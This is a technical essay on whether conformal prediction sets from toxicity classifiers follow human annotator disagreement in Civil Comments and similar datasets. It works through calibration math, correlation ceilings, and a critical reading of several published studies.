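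*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats every annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective, because background and culture shape what people find hateful. The majority label is the wrong target for a study of how people perceive comments, since it discards the differences between annotators.

The majority label in Civil Comments isn't well suited to either policy coverage or random-annotator coverage. Raters applied a definition of toxicity that refers to people's reactions, so their majority vote doesn't establish whether a comment breaks a particular site's policy. It also omits the votes of the raters in the minority. For policy coverage, a site can use its own moderators' labels to recalibrate a classifier trained on these data. Researchers who want random-annotator coverage can calibrate on the individual votes already in the dataset.

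Random-annotator coverage can still be low for a minority of annotators, because it averages over whoever annotated the comments. If one group casts 10% of the votes, the sets could cover only 54% of that group's votes and 94% of everyone else's, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for the group requires calibrating on its members' votes, which requires data that record who cast each vote.

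## Should set size be expected to follow disagreement?

A comment gets a two-label set because of the classifier's toxic probability p, while its disagreement score comes from people's votes. The two would match exactly if p always equalled the toxic fraction f. With the basic score and a single threshold q̂ of at least 0.5, a comment would then get both labels when

1 − q̂ ≤ f ≤ q̂

Subtracting 0.5 throughout gives |f − 0.5| ≤ q̂ − 0.5. Multiplying by −2, which reverses the inequality, and adding 1 gives

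1 − 2·|f − 0.5| ≥ 2(1 − q̂)

The left side is the disagreement score. At q̂ = 0.70, a comment gets both labels exactly when its score is at least 0.6, meaning at least 30% of people disagree with the majority. Among ten people, 7–3 is the most lopsided vote that qualifies.

The derivation works only if both labels have the same threshold. In the earlier example with a separate threshold for each class, comments with toxic probabilities from 0.10 to 0.20 got both labels. If p equalled f, these comments would have disagreement scores of only 0.2 to 0.4, and a comment that split annotators evenly would get the single label "toxic".

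The assumption that p equals f is reasonable if the "correct" label is a randomly chosen annotator's vote, because f is then the true probability of "toxic". The sets that Sadinle and colleagues proved to be smallest on average would give both labels to the most disputed comments, if the coverage target required any two-label sets. Stutz and colleagues call set size "a good indicator of the uncertainty", and Villate-Castillo and colleagues send two-label sets to moderators for much the same reason. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) also provides some evidence. In its experiment with GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, participants were less accurate on comments with larger sets. However, a comment can be difficult without being disputed, since people may all make the same mistake.

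The field's vocabulary makes set size and human disagreement sound more closely linked than they are. *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) describes the term "ambiguity region" from earlier work, meaning the inputs with both labels, and Sadinle and colleagues define a classifier's ambiguity as its average set size. But they assume that every case truly belongs to one class. A case is ambiguous in their sense if its class is hard to determine, which doesn't imply that both labels are acceptable.

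### Majority labels push probabilities towards 0 and 1

Most toxicity classifiers learn from majority labels, so even an ideal one estimates the outcome of a vote, not the toxic fraction. If 70% of people find a comment toxic and 11 annotators vote, the chance of at least six "toxic" votes is

Σ C(11, k)·0.7ᵏ·0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92, summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 11 annotators. At q̂ = 0.70, the comment gets the single label "toxic", although its disagreement score is 0.6 and it would have received both labels if p equalled f. The table shows how the effect grows with the number of votes behind each training label.

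| Votes per training label | Ideal probability for the 70% comment | Toxic fractions that get both labels at q̂ = 0.70 | Lowest disagreement score with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.95 |

With more annotators, the majority label becomes more reliable, but the classifier learns less about the disagreement behind it. The threshold q̂ would probably not stay at 0.70. If the classifier predicts majority labels well enough, q̂ falls below 0.5 and the two-label sets disappear.

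Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse this effect in a simplified setting where annotators vote independently and all weigh a text's features in the same way. A classifier fitted to every vote recovers the right probabilities. One fitted to majority labels has weights that are too large, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of annotators. Quadrupling a large panel therefore roughly doubles z, the input to the sigmoid function, which would move a probability of 0.70 to 0.84. Cheng and colleagues also find that majority labels are more robust when the classifier's assumptions about how annotators vote are wrong. A developer who only wants to predict the majority label may therefore have good reason to train on majority labels.

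Training on the votes helps, but it does not make p equal f. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of training on language, politeness and image data. On the language data, which had 100 votes per item, training on the votes raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy from 0.13 to 0.28. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also found that models trained on vote shares follow human uncertainty more closely. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), which had only three to five annotators per item, found little overall difference in the models' confidence.

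Checking a model's probabilities against majority labels also penalizes the model for satisfying p = f. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that this check counts a model as underconfident when it gives 0.62 to an answer chosen by 62% of people. Rescaling the probabilities to improve the score moves them further from the vote shares.

With an odd number of annotators, training on majority labels preserves the order of comments by disagreement. The closer f is to 0.5, the closer the ideal probability is to 0.5, so two-label sets still go to the most disputed comments, but to fewer of them. This order is hard for a real classifier to preserve when panels are large, because comments that 70% and 90% of people find toxic both have ideal probabilities close to 1.

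Even this guarantee doesn't hold for Civil Comments. Most of its comments have four raters, and a 2–2 tie counts as toxic. Under that rule, an ideal classifier would assign a toxic probability of 0.35 to a comment that 30% of people find toxic and 0.76 to one that 55% find toxic. At q̂ = 0.70, the first comment gets both labels and the second gets only "toxic", even though the second has the higher true disagreement score (0.9 versus 0.6).

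### Unfamiliar wording can produce two-label sets

Suppose two friends greet each other with a dialect word that appears in the training comments only as an insult. Annotators who know the dialect all label the greeting non-toxic, but the classifier gives it a toxic probability of 0.45. At q̂ = 0.70, its prediction set contains both labels even though its disagreement score is 0.

Such comments can also change other comments' sets by shifting the threshold. In the example with 19 calibration scores, suppose the comment that scored 0.10 is replaced by a dialect comment that scores 0.80 because the classifier misreads it. The 18th smallest score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so every new comment with a toxic probability between 0.20 and 0.80 now gets both labels. If p equalled f for those comments, the lowest disagreement score with a two-label set would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 without any change in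 people's opinions.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) interprets conformal measures of uncertainty as a combination of variation in the labels, errors in the model's estimates and the limited size of the calibration set. It doesn't try to separate these causes, and a moderator who sees only a two-label set can't do so either.

*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* nonetheless expects set size to reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty, because a single set of class probabilities cannot express epistemic uncertainty. This shows only that the probabilities do not identify epistemic uncertainty separately. Epistemic uncertainty can still produce a probability of 0.45, as in the dialect example. The paper also acknowledges that poor generalisation produces more multi-label sets, and that nobody has formalised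 the connection between set size and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Overconfidence can hide a dispute

A classifier can also be much more confident than an ideal predictor of majority votes. Yadav tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and lists four sarcastic or coded comments that the model gave a toxic probability of 0.96. The shares of raters who called them toxic were 30%, 40%, 59% and 60%. If 59% is the true toxic fraction for the third comment, the one about "a functioning brain" quoted earlier, an ideal predictor of 11-person majorities would give it a toxic probability of 0.73.

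At q̂ = 0.70, all four comments would get only the label "toxic". If p equalled f, all four would get both labels, because their disagreement scores range from 0.6 to 0.82. Two of the comments were labelled "toxic" by only a minority of annotators, so their predicted label would also differ from the majority label.

Yadav also reports that, on a random sample of comments, when the model gave a probability of 0.97, the average toxic fraction was only 0.49. This shows the model was overconfident, but not that all these comments were disputed. An average of 0.49 could also come from a mix of comments that nearly everyone finds toxic and comments that nearly everyone finds harmless.

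Conformal calibration can restore coverage for an overconfident model by raising q̂, but it does not correct the model's ranking of comments. A threshold of 0.96 would give both labels to all four of Yadav's comments, but also to every other comment with a toxic probability between 0.04 and 0.96, including many that people agree about. Any threshold that gives both labels to a disputed comment with a toxic probability of 0.96 also gives them to a unanimous one with a probability of 0.90.

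### The choice of α moves the cut-off

Even if p equals f, whoever sets α decides how much disagreement a comment needs to get both labels. The table applies 2(1 − q̂) to the thresholds from the example with 19 calibration comments.

| α | q̂ | Lowest disagreement score with both labels | Smallest minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 44% |
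| 0.20 | 0.43 | no two-label sets | – |

A comment with an 8–2 split gets both labels at α = 0.05 but only one at α = 0.10. Changing its description from "ambiguous" to "clear" on that basis would reflect only the change in α.

Small changes in α can change set sizes a lot when many calibration scores are nearly equal. In the radio galaxy study, almost all sets had one label at 84% coverage, while at 85% a substantial share had two or three. The researchers suspect the annotators contributed to this jump, because several of them chose the same class whenever an image was unclear.

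Using the labels' p-values directly avoids having to choose α. Chau and colleagues discuss the second-highest p-value, which is the value of α at which a set shrinks from two labels to one. With many labels, such measures can recover information that set size discards. With two labels and the basic score, however, the second-highest p-value depends only on how far the toxic probability is from 0.5, so it ranks comments in the same order as closeness to 0.5 would, apart from ties.

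### How high could a correlation be?

Researchers often test the link with a point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a yes/no variable and a numerical one. Here, the yes/no variable is whether a comment got both labels, and the numerical one is its disagreement score. The correlation equals

r = (M₁ − M₀)/σ · √(s(1 − s))

where M₁ and M₀ are the average disagreement scores of comments with and without both labels, σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and s is the share of comments with both labels.

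Even a perfect yes/no flag usually cannot reach a correlation of 1, because it treats scores of 0.55 and 0.95 as the same. Suppose disagreement scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exactly the upper half of the comments get both labels. The two averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and σ is 0.289, so

r = 0.5/0.289 · 0.5 ≈ 0.87

The ceiling is lower if fewer comments get both labels. With evenly spread scores, the gap between the averages is always 0.5 when the flag marks exactly the most disputed comments, so the formula becomes √(3s(1 − s)). The ceiling is then 0.69 if 20% of comments get both labels, 0.52 if 10% do and 0.38 if 5% do. It differs for other distributions. For example, a perfect flag could reach 1 if half the comments were unanimous and the other half evenly split.

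Noisy votes lower the ceiling further. Suppose toxic fractions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the flag marks exactly the comments whose true disagreement score is at least 0.5. If the researcher has to estimate disagreement from a few random raters, this perfect flag will have the following correlations with the measured score:

| Raters per comment | Correlation for a perfect flag |
|---|---|
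| 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| unlimited | 0.87 |

A measured correlation of 0.3 would therefore be fairly strong with four raters and weak with 100. Dividing it by the ceiling would not reliably correct it, because real toxic fractions are not spread evenly and their true distribution is usually unknown.

The radio galaxy researchers faced both problems. They let annotators choose a third class partly because two classes would have allowed only one-label and full sets. They also had only 4.7 annotations per image on average, and concluded that they could see only broad trends because set sizes and disagreement values were both coarse.

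### What a fair test needs

A fair test requires many raters per comment, but selecting comments that have many raters changes the sample. Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only the comments in Civil Comments with at least ten annotators. This left about 388,000 of roughly two million comments and raised the share of toxic ones from 7.93% to 38.52%. Most of the comments they kept had disagreement scores above 0.4.

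A sample with extra disputed comments can make two-label sets look more useful than they would be on a forum. Suppose the classifier gives both labels to half of all disputed comments and 10% of the others. If half the sample is disputed, 83% of the two-label sets belong to disputed comments. If only 10% is disputed, the figure drops to 36%, even though the classifier gives both labels to each kind of comment at the same rate as before. Yadav combined about 119,000 comments, selected to include more with toxic fractions between 0.2 and 0.8, with about 25,000 random ones, and labelled the random sample separately so that it could be used for estimates about ordinary comments. Drawing comments at random and collecting more votes on each would be better but more expensive.

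The test should also compare two-label sets with the classifier's raw probability. Yadav measures how close that probability is to 0.5 as 1 − |2p − 1|, which is the disagreement formula with p in place of f. The basic score with a single threshold amounts to a cut-off on this number, so flagging the same number of comments by raw probability would select the same comments, apart from ties. Any tendency of the two-label sets to follow disagreement therefore comes from the classifier's probabilities, not from the conformal step. Writing about decisions, Hullman and colleagues similarly point out that a person can see from a calibrated probability how credible each label is, whereas a set does not distinguish between the labels it contains.

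With 100,000 comments, a correlation of 0.01 between set size and disagreement would be statistically significant but useless to a moderator. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of two-label sets that belong to disputed comments, and recall is the share of disputed comments that get both labels. Both require a definition of "disputed", which the researcher should choose before seeing the results.

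In the table, a disputed comment has a disagreement score of at least 0.6, and toxic fractions are assumed to be evenly spread, with no noise in the votes. Under these assumptions, 40% of comments are disputed, so assigning both labels at random would have a precision of 40%.

| Classifier and threshold | Comments with both labels | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p equals f, q̂ = 0.70 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |
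| p equals f, q̂ = 0.91 | 82% | 49% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Ideal predictor of 11-person majorities, q̂ = 0.70 | 15% | 100% | 38% | 0.62 |

The correlations of 0.67 and 0.62 are similar, but the results for a moderation team would be very different. With the threshold of 0.91, about half the comments sent for review would not be disputed. With the classifier trained on majorities, every comment sent for review would be disputed, but moderators would not see 62% of the disputed comments.

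## Do two-label sets pick out the disputed comments in Civil Comments?

Two-label sets pick out disputed comments only weakly, according to the most direct test so far. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on Civil Comments, built conformal sets from its scores and compared the sets with the annotators' votes. Comments with two-label sets were more disputed on average than the others, but the correlation was only 0.277. A second output, which the researchers trained to predict disagreement, had a correlation of about 0.46.

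The study first appeared in 2024. In September 2025 Villate-Castillo and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Neurocomputing*, with a new title but the same conclusions in its abstract.

### The comments and the classifier

The study uses only comments with at least ten annotators, which leaves 315,685 for training, 33,611 for validation and 38,855 for testing. This filter raised the share of toxic comments from 7.9% to 38.5%. Most of the remaining comments have disagreement scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

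Before training, the researchers removed emojis, accents and HTML tags and restored disguised swear words. If annotators saw the original text, they had cues the classifier lacked, such as an emoji marking a joke.

The classifier is DistilBERT, trained on majority labels with a focal loss, which gives less weight to comments the model already classifies correctly with high probability. Majority labels push even an ideal classifier's probabilities towards 0 and 1, so one would expect a weak link between its prediction sets and human disagreement.

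Villate-Castillo and colleagues set α to 0.1 and calibrated on the validation comments in three ways: with one threshold for both labels, with a separate threshold for each class, and with conformal risk control. These are the results for the plain classifier, which has only the toxicity output:

| Method | Coverage | Correlation of two-label sets with disagreement | Two-label comments that the classifier got wrong | F1 of the single labels |
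|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90.1% | 0.277 | 40.8% | 0.805 |
| One threshold per class | 90% | 0.242 | 35.3% | 0.829 |
| Conformal risk control | 90.1% | 0.276 | 40.8% | 0.805 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Limiting the share of missed labels amounts to ordinary conformal prediction when each comment has exactly one true label, as here, so the third row is not independent evidence.

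Two problems could have affected coverage. Training stopped when the loss no longer improved, and if the researchers measured that loss on the validation comments, they used the same comments to choose the model and to calibrate it. The validation and test comments may also differ slightly. If they come from the two competition test sets listed on TensorFlow's *jigsaw_unintended_bias* page, which have 97,320 comments each, the ten-annotator filter kept 35% of one and 40% of the other, too large a difference for a random split. Neither problem visibly affected measured coverage, which is 0.1 percentage points from the target. Chance alone would move it by about 0.2 points with samples of this size.

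### What a correlation of 0.277 means

The two-label flag accounts for 7.7% of the variance in disagreement scores (the squared correlation), or 5.9% with class-conditional thresholds. Guessing each comment's disagreement score from the size of its set would be only slightly more accurate than guessing the average every time.

Noise in the votes explains part of this, but probably not most of it. In the simplified setting of the previous section, a perfect flag for the more disputed half of the comments had a correlation of 0.64 with the disagreement measured by ten raters. Villate-Castillo and colleagues conclude that the plain classifier's uncertainty is "still reasonably aligned with comment ambiguity". That seems generous, since its flag explains less than a tenth of the variance.

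The paper's printed formula for the correlation almost certainly has the wrong sign. It subtracts the average disagreement of the flagged comments from that of the unflagged ones, so a positive result would mean that two-label sets go to the *less* disputed comments. But elsewhere in the results, the classifier gave both labels to 43% of the disputed comments and 24% of the others, which is only possible if the link is positive.

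The 43% in that second pair of figures is probably the share of disputed comments found, although the study lists it under the heading for the share of flagged comments that the classifier got wrong. According to the text, the plain classifier could find at most around 45% of disputed comments, which matches the 45.1% listed for class-conditional thresholds, and the combined scores listed alongside are about right on this reading. The same table gives a correlation of 0.258 for all three methods, which differs slightly from the values above but doesn't affect the argument.

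The two-label sets missed more than half of the disputed comments. A disputed comment was 1.8 times as likely as an undisputed one to get both labels, or 1.6 times as likely when each class had its own threshold.

### The sets are better at finding errors

Villate-Castillo and colleagues give neither the classifier's accuracy nor the share of comments that got both labels, although the scripts and log files that they published on GitHub should contain both. One can narrow these down from the results. Every mistake the classifier makes ends up either as a wrong singleton set or inside a two-label set. There are no empty sets, because fixed thresholds cannot produce empty sets and two-label sets together. Hence

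classifier error = (1 − coverage) + (share of two-label comments it got wrong) × (share of two-label sets)

24% of undisputed comments and 43% of disputed comments get two-label sets, so the share among all comments must lie between 24% and 43%. With one threshold, the classifier's error is then between 9.9% + 0.408 × 24% = 20% and 9.9% + 0.408 × 43% = 27%.

The study also reports an F1 of 0.716 for the classifier on all comments. If that refers to the toxic class, and if the classifier missed about as many toxic comments as it flagged wrongly, the error is 22% and the share of two-label sets 29%. On those assumptions, 1,000 test comments would divide as follows:

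| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 120 | 174 | 294 |
| One label | 99 | 607 | 706 |
| Total | 219 | 781 | 1,000 |

The classifier was wrong about 41% of the comments with both labels and an estimated 14% of those with one. The estimate could be as low as 13% or as high as 17%, so errors were at least twice as common among comments with two-label sets. By this estimate, the two-label sets included 55% of the classifier's errors and 22% of its correct predictions, a ratio of 2.5. The corresponding ratio for disputed comments was 1.8. Set size is therefore a moderately useful warning that the classifier may be wrong, and a less useful sign that people disagree.

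An error rate of 41% is also close to the highest one could hope for. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, its error rate would be at most 50%, and would reach that only for comments with a probability of exactly 0.5. If it were wrong about more than half of the two-label comments, reversing its answers on them would make it more accurate.

Disagreement itself causes some of these errors, because the panel's majority on a divisive comment can differ from the public's by chance. Even a perfect classifier's errors would therefore overlap with disputes, which may partly explain the correlation of 0.277.

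The estimate also implies that class-conditional thresholds would give moderators 15% more work without catching more errors. The classifier and coverage are the same, so about the same number of errors must end up in two-label sets. But with class-conditional thresholds only 35% of those sets contain an error, so there have to be more of them, about 337 per 1,000 comments compared with 294. The single labels do have a higher F1, probably because separate thresholds leave fewer toxic comments with the wrong single label.

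For any share of two-label sets between 24% and 43%, a correlation of 0.277 implies that comments with both labels had an average disagreement score about 0.6 standard deviations above the others. If the scores in both groups roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen two-label comment would be more disputed than a randomly chosen single-label comment about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

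### Predicting disagreement directly

Villate-Castillo and colleagues gave the network a second output because they did not expect the classifier alone to find all disputed comments. Both outputs use the list of numbers that DistilBERT computes for a comment. The first gives the toxic probability, and the second predicts a disagreement score between 0 and 1. Only the second is trained on the disagreement scores of the training comments, which reflect how close each vote was.

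The researchers trained three versions of this joint model. Two treat disagreement as continuous and differ only in their loss, which is squared error for one and binary cross-entropy for the other. The third divides the disagreement scale into 20 equal bins and predicts the bin. For comparison, they trained two separate networks, one for toxicity and one for disagreement.

The continuous versions missed the measured disagreement score by 0.17 on average. With ten annotators, changing one vote usually moves the score by 0.2, so the average error was slightly less than the effect of one vote. Much of this error must be sampling noise. If 70% of people find a comment toxic, its true score is 0.6, but a prediction of exactly 0.6 would still miss the score from ten random votes by 0.20 on average. The noise is smaller for comments with hundreds of annotators.

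The disagreement prediction then gets its own conformal interval. In the simplest version, the nonconformity score is the distance between the measured and the predicted disagreement, and the threshold q̂ comes from the validation comments as usual. The interval is

predicted disagreement ± q̂

and should contain the measured score 90% of the time. It did, but the average interval was 0.64 wide, which corresponds to a q̂ of about 0.32. A comment with a predicted score of 0.5 would get an interval from 0.18 to 0.82. That covers everything from a vote of roughly nine to one to a vote of roughly six to four, so the interval says little about any one comment.

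The researchers tried three other ways to build the interval:

- The first divides each miss by the predicted score, so the interval is wider when predicted disagreement is higher.
- The second divides it by an estimate of how large the miss will be, which comes from similar comments.
- The third works with the 20 bins and includes every bin that looks plausible enough.

The intervals from the last of these contained the measured score only 79 to 80% of the time, about ten points below the target. With more than 33,000 calibration comments, chance cannot explain a gap that large, so either the method's assumptions did not hold or its implementation was wrong.

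For the intervals that grow with the prediction, the correlation between width and measured disagreement was 0.50. Their width is the predicted score multiplied by a constant, unless the interval is cut off at the end of the scale, so this correlation mainly reflects how well the network's prediction follows the votes. When the width came from the expected size of the prediction error, the correlation was practically zero. This means that how hard a comment's disagreement is to predict has little to do with how much people disagree about it.

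### The review rule and how it compares

In the full system, a comment goes to a moderator if its prediction set has both labels or if the upper end of its disagreement interval reaches a cut-off, γ. Suppose γ is 0.7 and q̂ is 0.32. A comment with a predicted disagreement score of 0.5 has an upper end of 0.82 and goes to review. One with a score of 0.3 has an upper end of 0.62 and doesn't, unless its prediction set has both labels. The moderators choose γ based on how much disagreement they want to see.

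To compare models, Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the cut-off so that the intervals flagged 85% of the disputed comments, then measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of undisputed comments that were also flagged. The table shows the plain two-label sets beside the joint model with the continuous versions of the disagreement output.

| Signal | Correlation with disagreement | Disputed comments flagged | Undisputed comments flagged |
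|---|---|---|---|
| Two-label sets, one threshold | 0.28 | 43% | 24% |
| Two-label sets, one threshold per class | 0.24 | 45% | 28% |
| Disagreement interval, fixed width | 0.46–0.47 | 85% | 56% |
| Disagreement interval, width grows with prediction | 0.46–0.47 | 85% | 57–58% |
| Disagreement interval, width from expected miss | 0.34–0.35 | 85% | 65% |

A correlation of 0.46 accounts for 21% of the variance, almost three times as much as the two-label sets do. The false-positive rates are harder to compare, because the intervals flag twice as many disputed comments and also twice as many undisputed ones. To find 85% of the disputed comments, a site that reviewed every two-label comment and then added others at random would also review 80% of the undisputed comments. With the intervals, it would review 56% of them, so the intervals are clearly the better signal.

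Adding the two-label sets to the interval rule would still leave moderators with a lot of comments to review. The interval rule alone would send them at least 56% of all comments, before adding any two-label sets it missed. The estimate of 29% two-label sets implies that roughly 30% of the test comments counted as disputed. If so, the interval rule would flag about 65% of all comments, and 39% of those would be disputed. The two-label sets would flag 30% of comments, and 44% of those would be disputed. Their precision is slightly higher only because they flag far fewer comments. A stricter cut-off on predicted disagreement might well beat them at that workload too, but the study gives no results for one.

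The first two kinds of interval perform almost equally because adding the same q̂ to every prediction, or multiplying every prediction by the same number, leaves the comments in the same order. Once the researchers choose the cut-off to catch 85% of the disputed comments, both rules should flag nearly the same comments as a cut-off on the raw prediction. The improvement over the two-label sets therefore comes from training on the votes, not from the conformal step. In the last row, where the conformal step does change the order, the results get worse.

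The results for the bin version are less consistent. Its cut-off was set to catch 95% of disputed comments. The joint model's correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.41 depending on the interval, and the intervals with the coverage problem had both the lowest correlations and the lowest false-positive rates (40 to 43%). These two results are hard to reconcile, and it would be unwise to rely on them, because a rule that flagged 95% of the disputed comments and only 43% of the others would normally correlate strongly with disagreement.

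### Why the combined score is misleading

The study summarises the review process with three measures:

- **MURE** (model uncertainty-aware review efficiency) is the share of two-label comments that the classifier got wrong, which was 41% for the plain classifier.
- **CARE** (comment ambiguity-aware review efficiency) is the share of disputed comments that the system flags as disputed.
- **Review F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 · MURE · CARE / (MURE + CARE).

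Review F1 combines precision at finding the classifier's errors with recall at finding disputes, whereas an ordinary F1 combines precision and recall for the same task. Review F1 also leaves out the disagreement rule's false positives.

The plain classifier had a review F1 of 0.42 and the joint model about 0.55. Nearly all of this gain comes from setting CARE at 85%, since MURE hardly changed. A system that marked every comment as disputed would raise review F1 further, to 0.58, with CARE at 100% and MURE still at 0.408, but moderators would have to read every comment. The bin version also scored 0.58, helped by its CARE of 95%.

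MURE can mislead in a different way, because it may rise when a classifier gets worse and makes more mistakes on the comments it flags. A higher MURE is an improvement only if the classifier's overall error stays the same.

### Joint training barely changes the two-label sets

A network that has to predict disagreement might also learn to give disputed comments less extreme toxic probabilities. Its two-label sets would then follow disagreement more closely, even without the second output. With one threshold for both labels, the effect was very small:

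| Model | Coverage | Correlation with disagreement | MURE | F1 of the single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 90.1% | 0.277 | 40.8% | 0.805 |
| Joint, cross-entropy | 90.0% | 0.283 | 40.8% | 0.807 |
| Joint, squared error | 89.8% | 0.278 | 41.1% | 0.812 |
| Joint, bins | 89.8% | 0.277 | 42.0% | 0.809 |

The largest rise in correlation, from 0.277 to 0.283, adds about a third of a percentage point to the share of variance explained. The largest rise in MURE amounts to 12 more classifier errors for every 1,000 comments given both labels. That rise came from the bin version, which also had the worst log loss of the four models, so the extra errors may not reflect better uncertainty estimates.

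Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe these as clear improvements, which is hard to justify because they fixed the random seeds and report a single figure for each model, with no measure of spread. Retraining the same network from another seed often changes its results slightly, and could easily produce a difference of 0.006. The direction is at least consistent, since all three joint models had slightly higher correlations than the plain classifier with either kind of threshold.

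The researchers also argue that better-calibrated probabilities should improve conformal sets. The plain classifier had plenty of room for improvement, since its log loss was 0.64 and giving every comment a toxic probability of 0.5 would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. However, with one threshold, better calibration can help the sets pick out disputed comments only if it changes which comments lie closest to 0.5, and joint training apparently made few such changes.

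The comparison with two separate networks also shows that training some output on the votes matters most, and that it makes little difference whether that output shares a network with the classifier. For the fixed-width intervals, separate networks had correlations of 0.45 to 0.46 and false-positive rates of 56 to 57%, almost the same as the joint model. For the intervals that grow with the prediction, the joint model flagged 2 to 4 percentage points fewer of the undisputed comments. With a shared network, a site doesn't have to run two networks on every comment. Sharing also slightly improved the disagreement predictions, reducing the average error from 0.169 to 0.166 in the cross-entropy version.

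### Would the results carry over to an ordinary forum?

In the revised version of the study, the researchers acknowledge that the comments they used are much more evenly split between toxic and non-toxic than real traffic, and that they have not tested the system on an imbalanced mix. This limits the result more than the errors in the tables do. The two-label sets exist only because the classifier was right less than 90% of the time. On the unfiltered mix, a decent classifier would exceed 90%, and with the same α there would be no two-label sets to correlate with disagreement.

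A site could avoid this by keeping the study's thresholds or requiring higher coverage, but precision would then be a problem. If 43% of disputed comments and 24% of the others still received two-label sets, but only one comment in ten was disputed, about one in six comments with two-label sets would be disputed.

The flagging rates could also change in either direction. The filter removed many comments that nearly everyone considers harmless. A classifier would give most of them a single label, so including them could strengthen the link between set size and disagreement and lower the share of undisputed comments flagged. But most of the removed comments have only four raters, and their noisier scores would weaken the measured correlation.

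The study also involved no moderators. It counts a review as useful when the crowd workers' majority label differs from the classifier's answer, which assumes that a moderator would agree with the majority. But a moderator applying the site's own policy might well decide against a six-to-four majority.

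## Does the pattern hold for other models, data and tasks?

Set size also follows human disagreement only weakly or moderately in other tasks. Two image studies measured the link directly and found correlations from about zero to 0.46. For Civil Comments, Villate-Castillo and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. A study of language models and harmful posts reports that the models' uncertainty rises with disagreement, but it measures nonconformity scores instead of set sizes, and those scores can rise even when the model's probabilities stay the same.

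### Language models on graded scales

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, tested two small language models (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B) and two larger ones (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on posts that people had rated on scales with four or five levels. They gave each model a post with a short instruction, such as to rate the post's violence from 0 to 4, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They did not train the models on the human ratings.

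They sorted the posts by the share of annotators who chose the most popular level:

| Dataset and rating | Posts | Annotators per post | Unanimous | Qualified majority (above 66%) | Absolute majority (50 to 66%) | Relative majority (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, hate speech | 627 | 5.5 | 2% | 31% | 4% | 63% |
| CADE, unacceptability | 2,094 | 5.7 | 11% | 34% | 21% | 34% |
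| Disentangling, offensiveness | 4,554 | 32.3 | 0.5% | 18% | 22% | 60% |
| MHS, violence | 39,461 | 5.9 | 36% | 28% | 0.3% | 35% |

The posts in Disentangling come from Wikipedia talk pages and Civil Comments. Annotators are rarely unanimous, partly because the rating scales are fine-grained. Two annotators who choose 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 count as disagreeing, although both consider the post offensive.

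Lai and colleagues conclude that all four models became more uncertain as annotators disagreed more. The paper's text and tables put no number on this increase. Its meaning also depends on the nonconformity score, which is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of how far probabilities lie from an outcome. If there are K levels and an annotator chose level y, the score is

(1/K) · [(1 − p(y))² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other levels]

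On a five-level scale, three different predictions give these scores:

| Model's probabilities | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 for the annotator's level, 0.025 for each other level | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 for every level | 0.16 |
| 0.9 for one wrong level, 0.025 for each other level | 0.35 |

The score is highest when the model confidently predicts a different label from the annotator's, and intermediate when the model is completely undecided. A high score therefore indicates a mismatch with the annotator, not necessarily that the model is uncertain.

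The average score also tends to rise with disagreement simply because of how it is calculated. Suppose a model gives level 0 a probability of 0.9 and each other level 0.025 for two posts. All the raters of the first post chose level 0, so its average score is 0.0025. The raters of the second split evenly between levels 0 and 1, so its average is 0.18. Conformal prediction would give both posts the same set because the model's probabilities are identical.

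Lai and colleagues subtract the score of the model's own preferred level before averaging. The squared terms then cancel, which leaves

(2/K) · [p(model's level) − p(annotator's level)]

In the example, this value is 0 for the unanimous post and averages 0.175 for the divided one, so the problem remains. A rise in these scores is compatible with larger prediction sets for disputed posts but does not show that the sets would be larger. Lai and colleagues use calibration data to make the scores comparable across datasets, but they do not choose a coverage target or form prediction sets.

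### Confidence in labels that nobody chose

Lai and colleagues call a model's answer a ghost prediction if none of the post's annotators chose it. Smaller models were more confident across all predictions, but larger models were more confident on ghost predictions. They suggest that larger training corpora carry stronger majority-culture norms, which could make a model confident exactly where its answer conflicts with other people's views.

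A simpler possible explanation is that the comparison covers different posts for each model, because the smaller models generally made more ghost predictions. If a larger model contradicts every annotator only on unusual posts, its confidence there cannot be compared directly with a smaller model's confidence on a broader selection.

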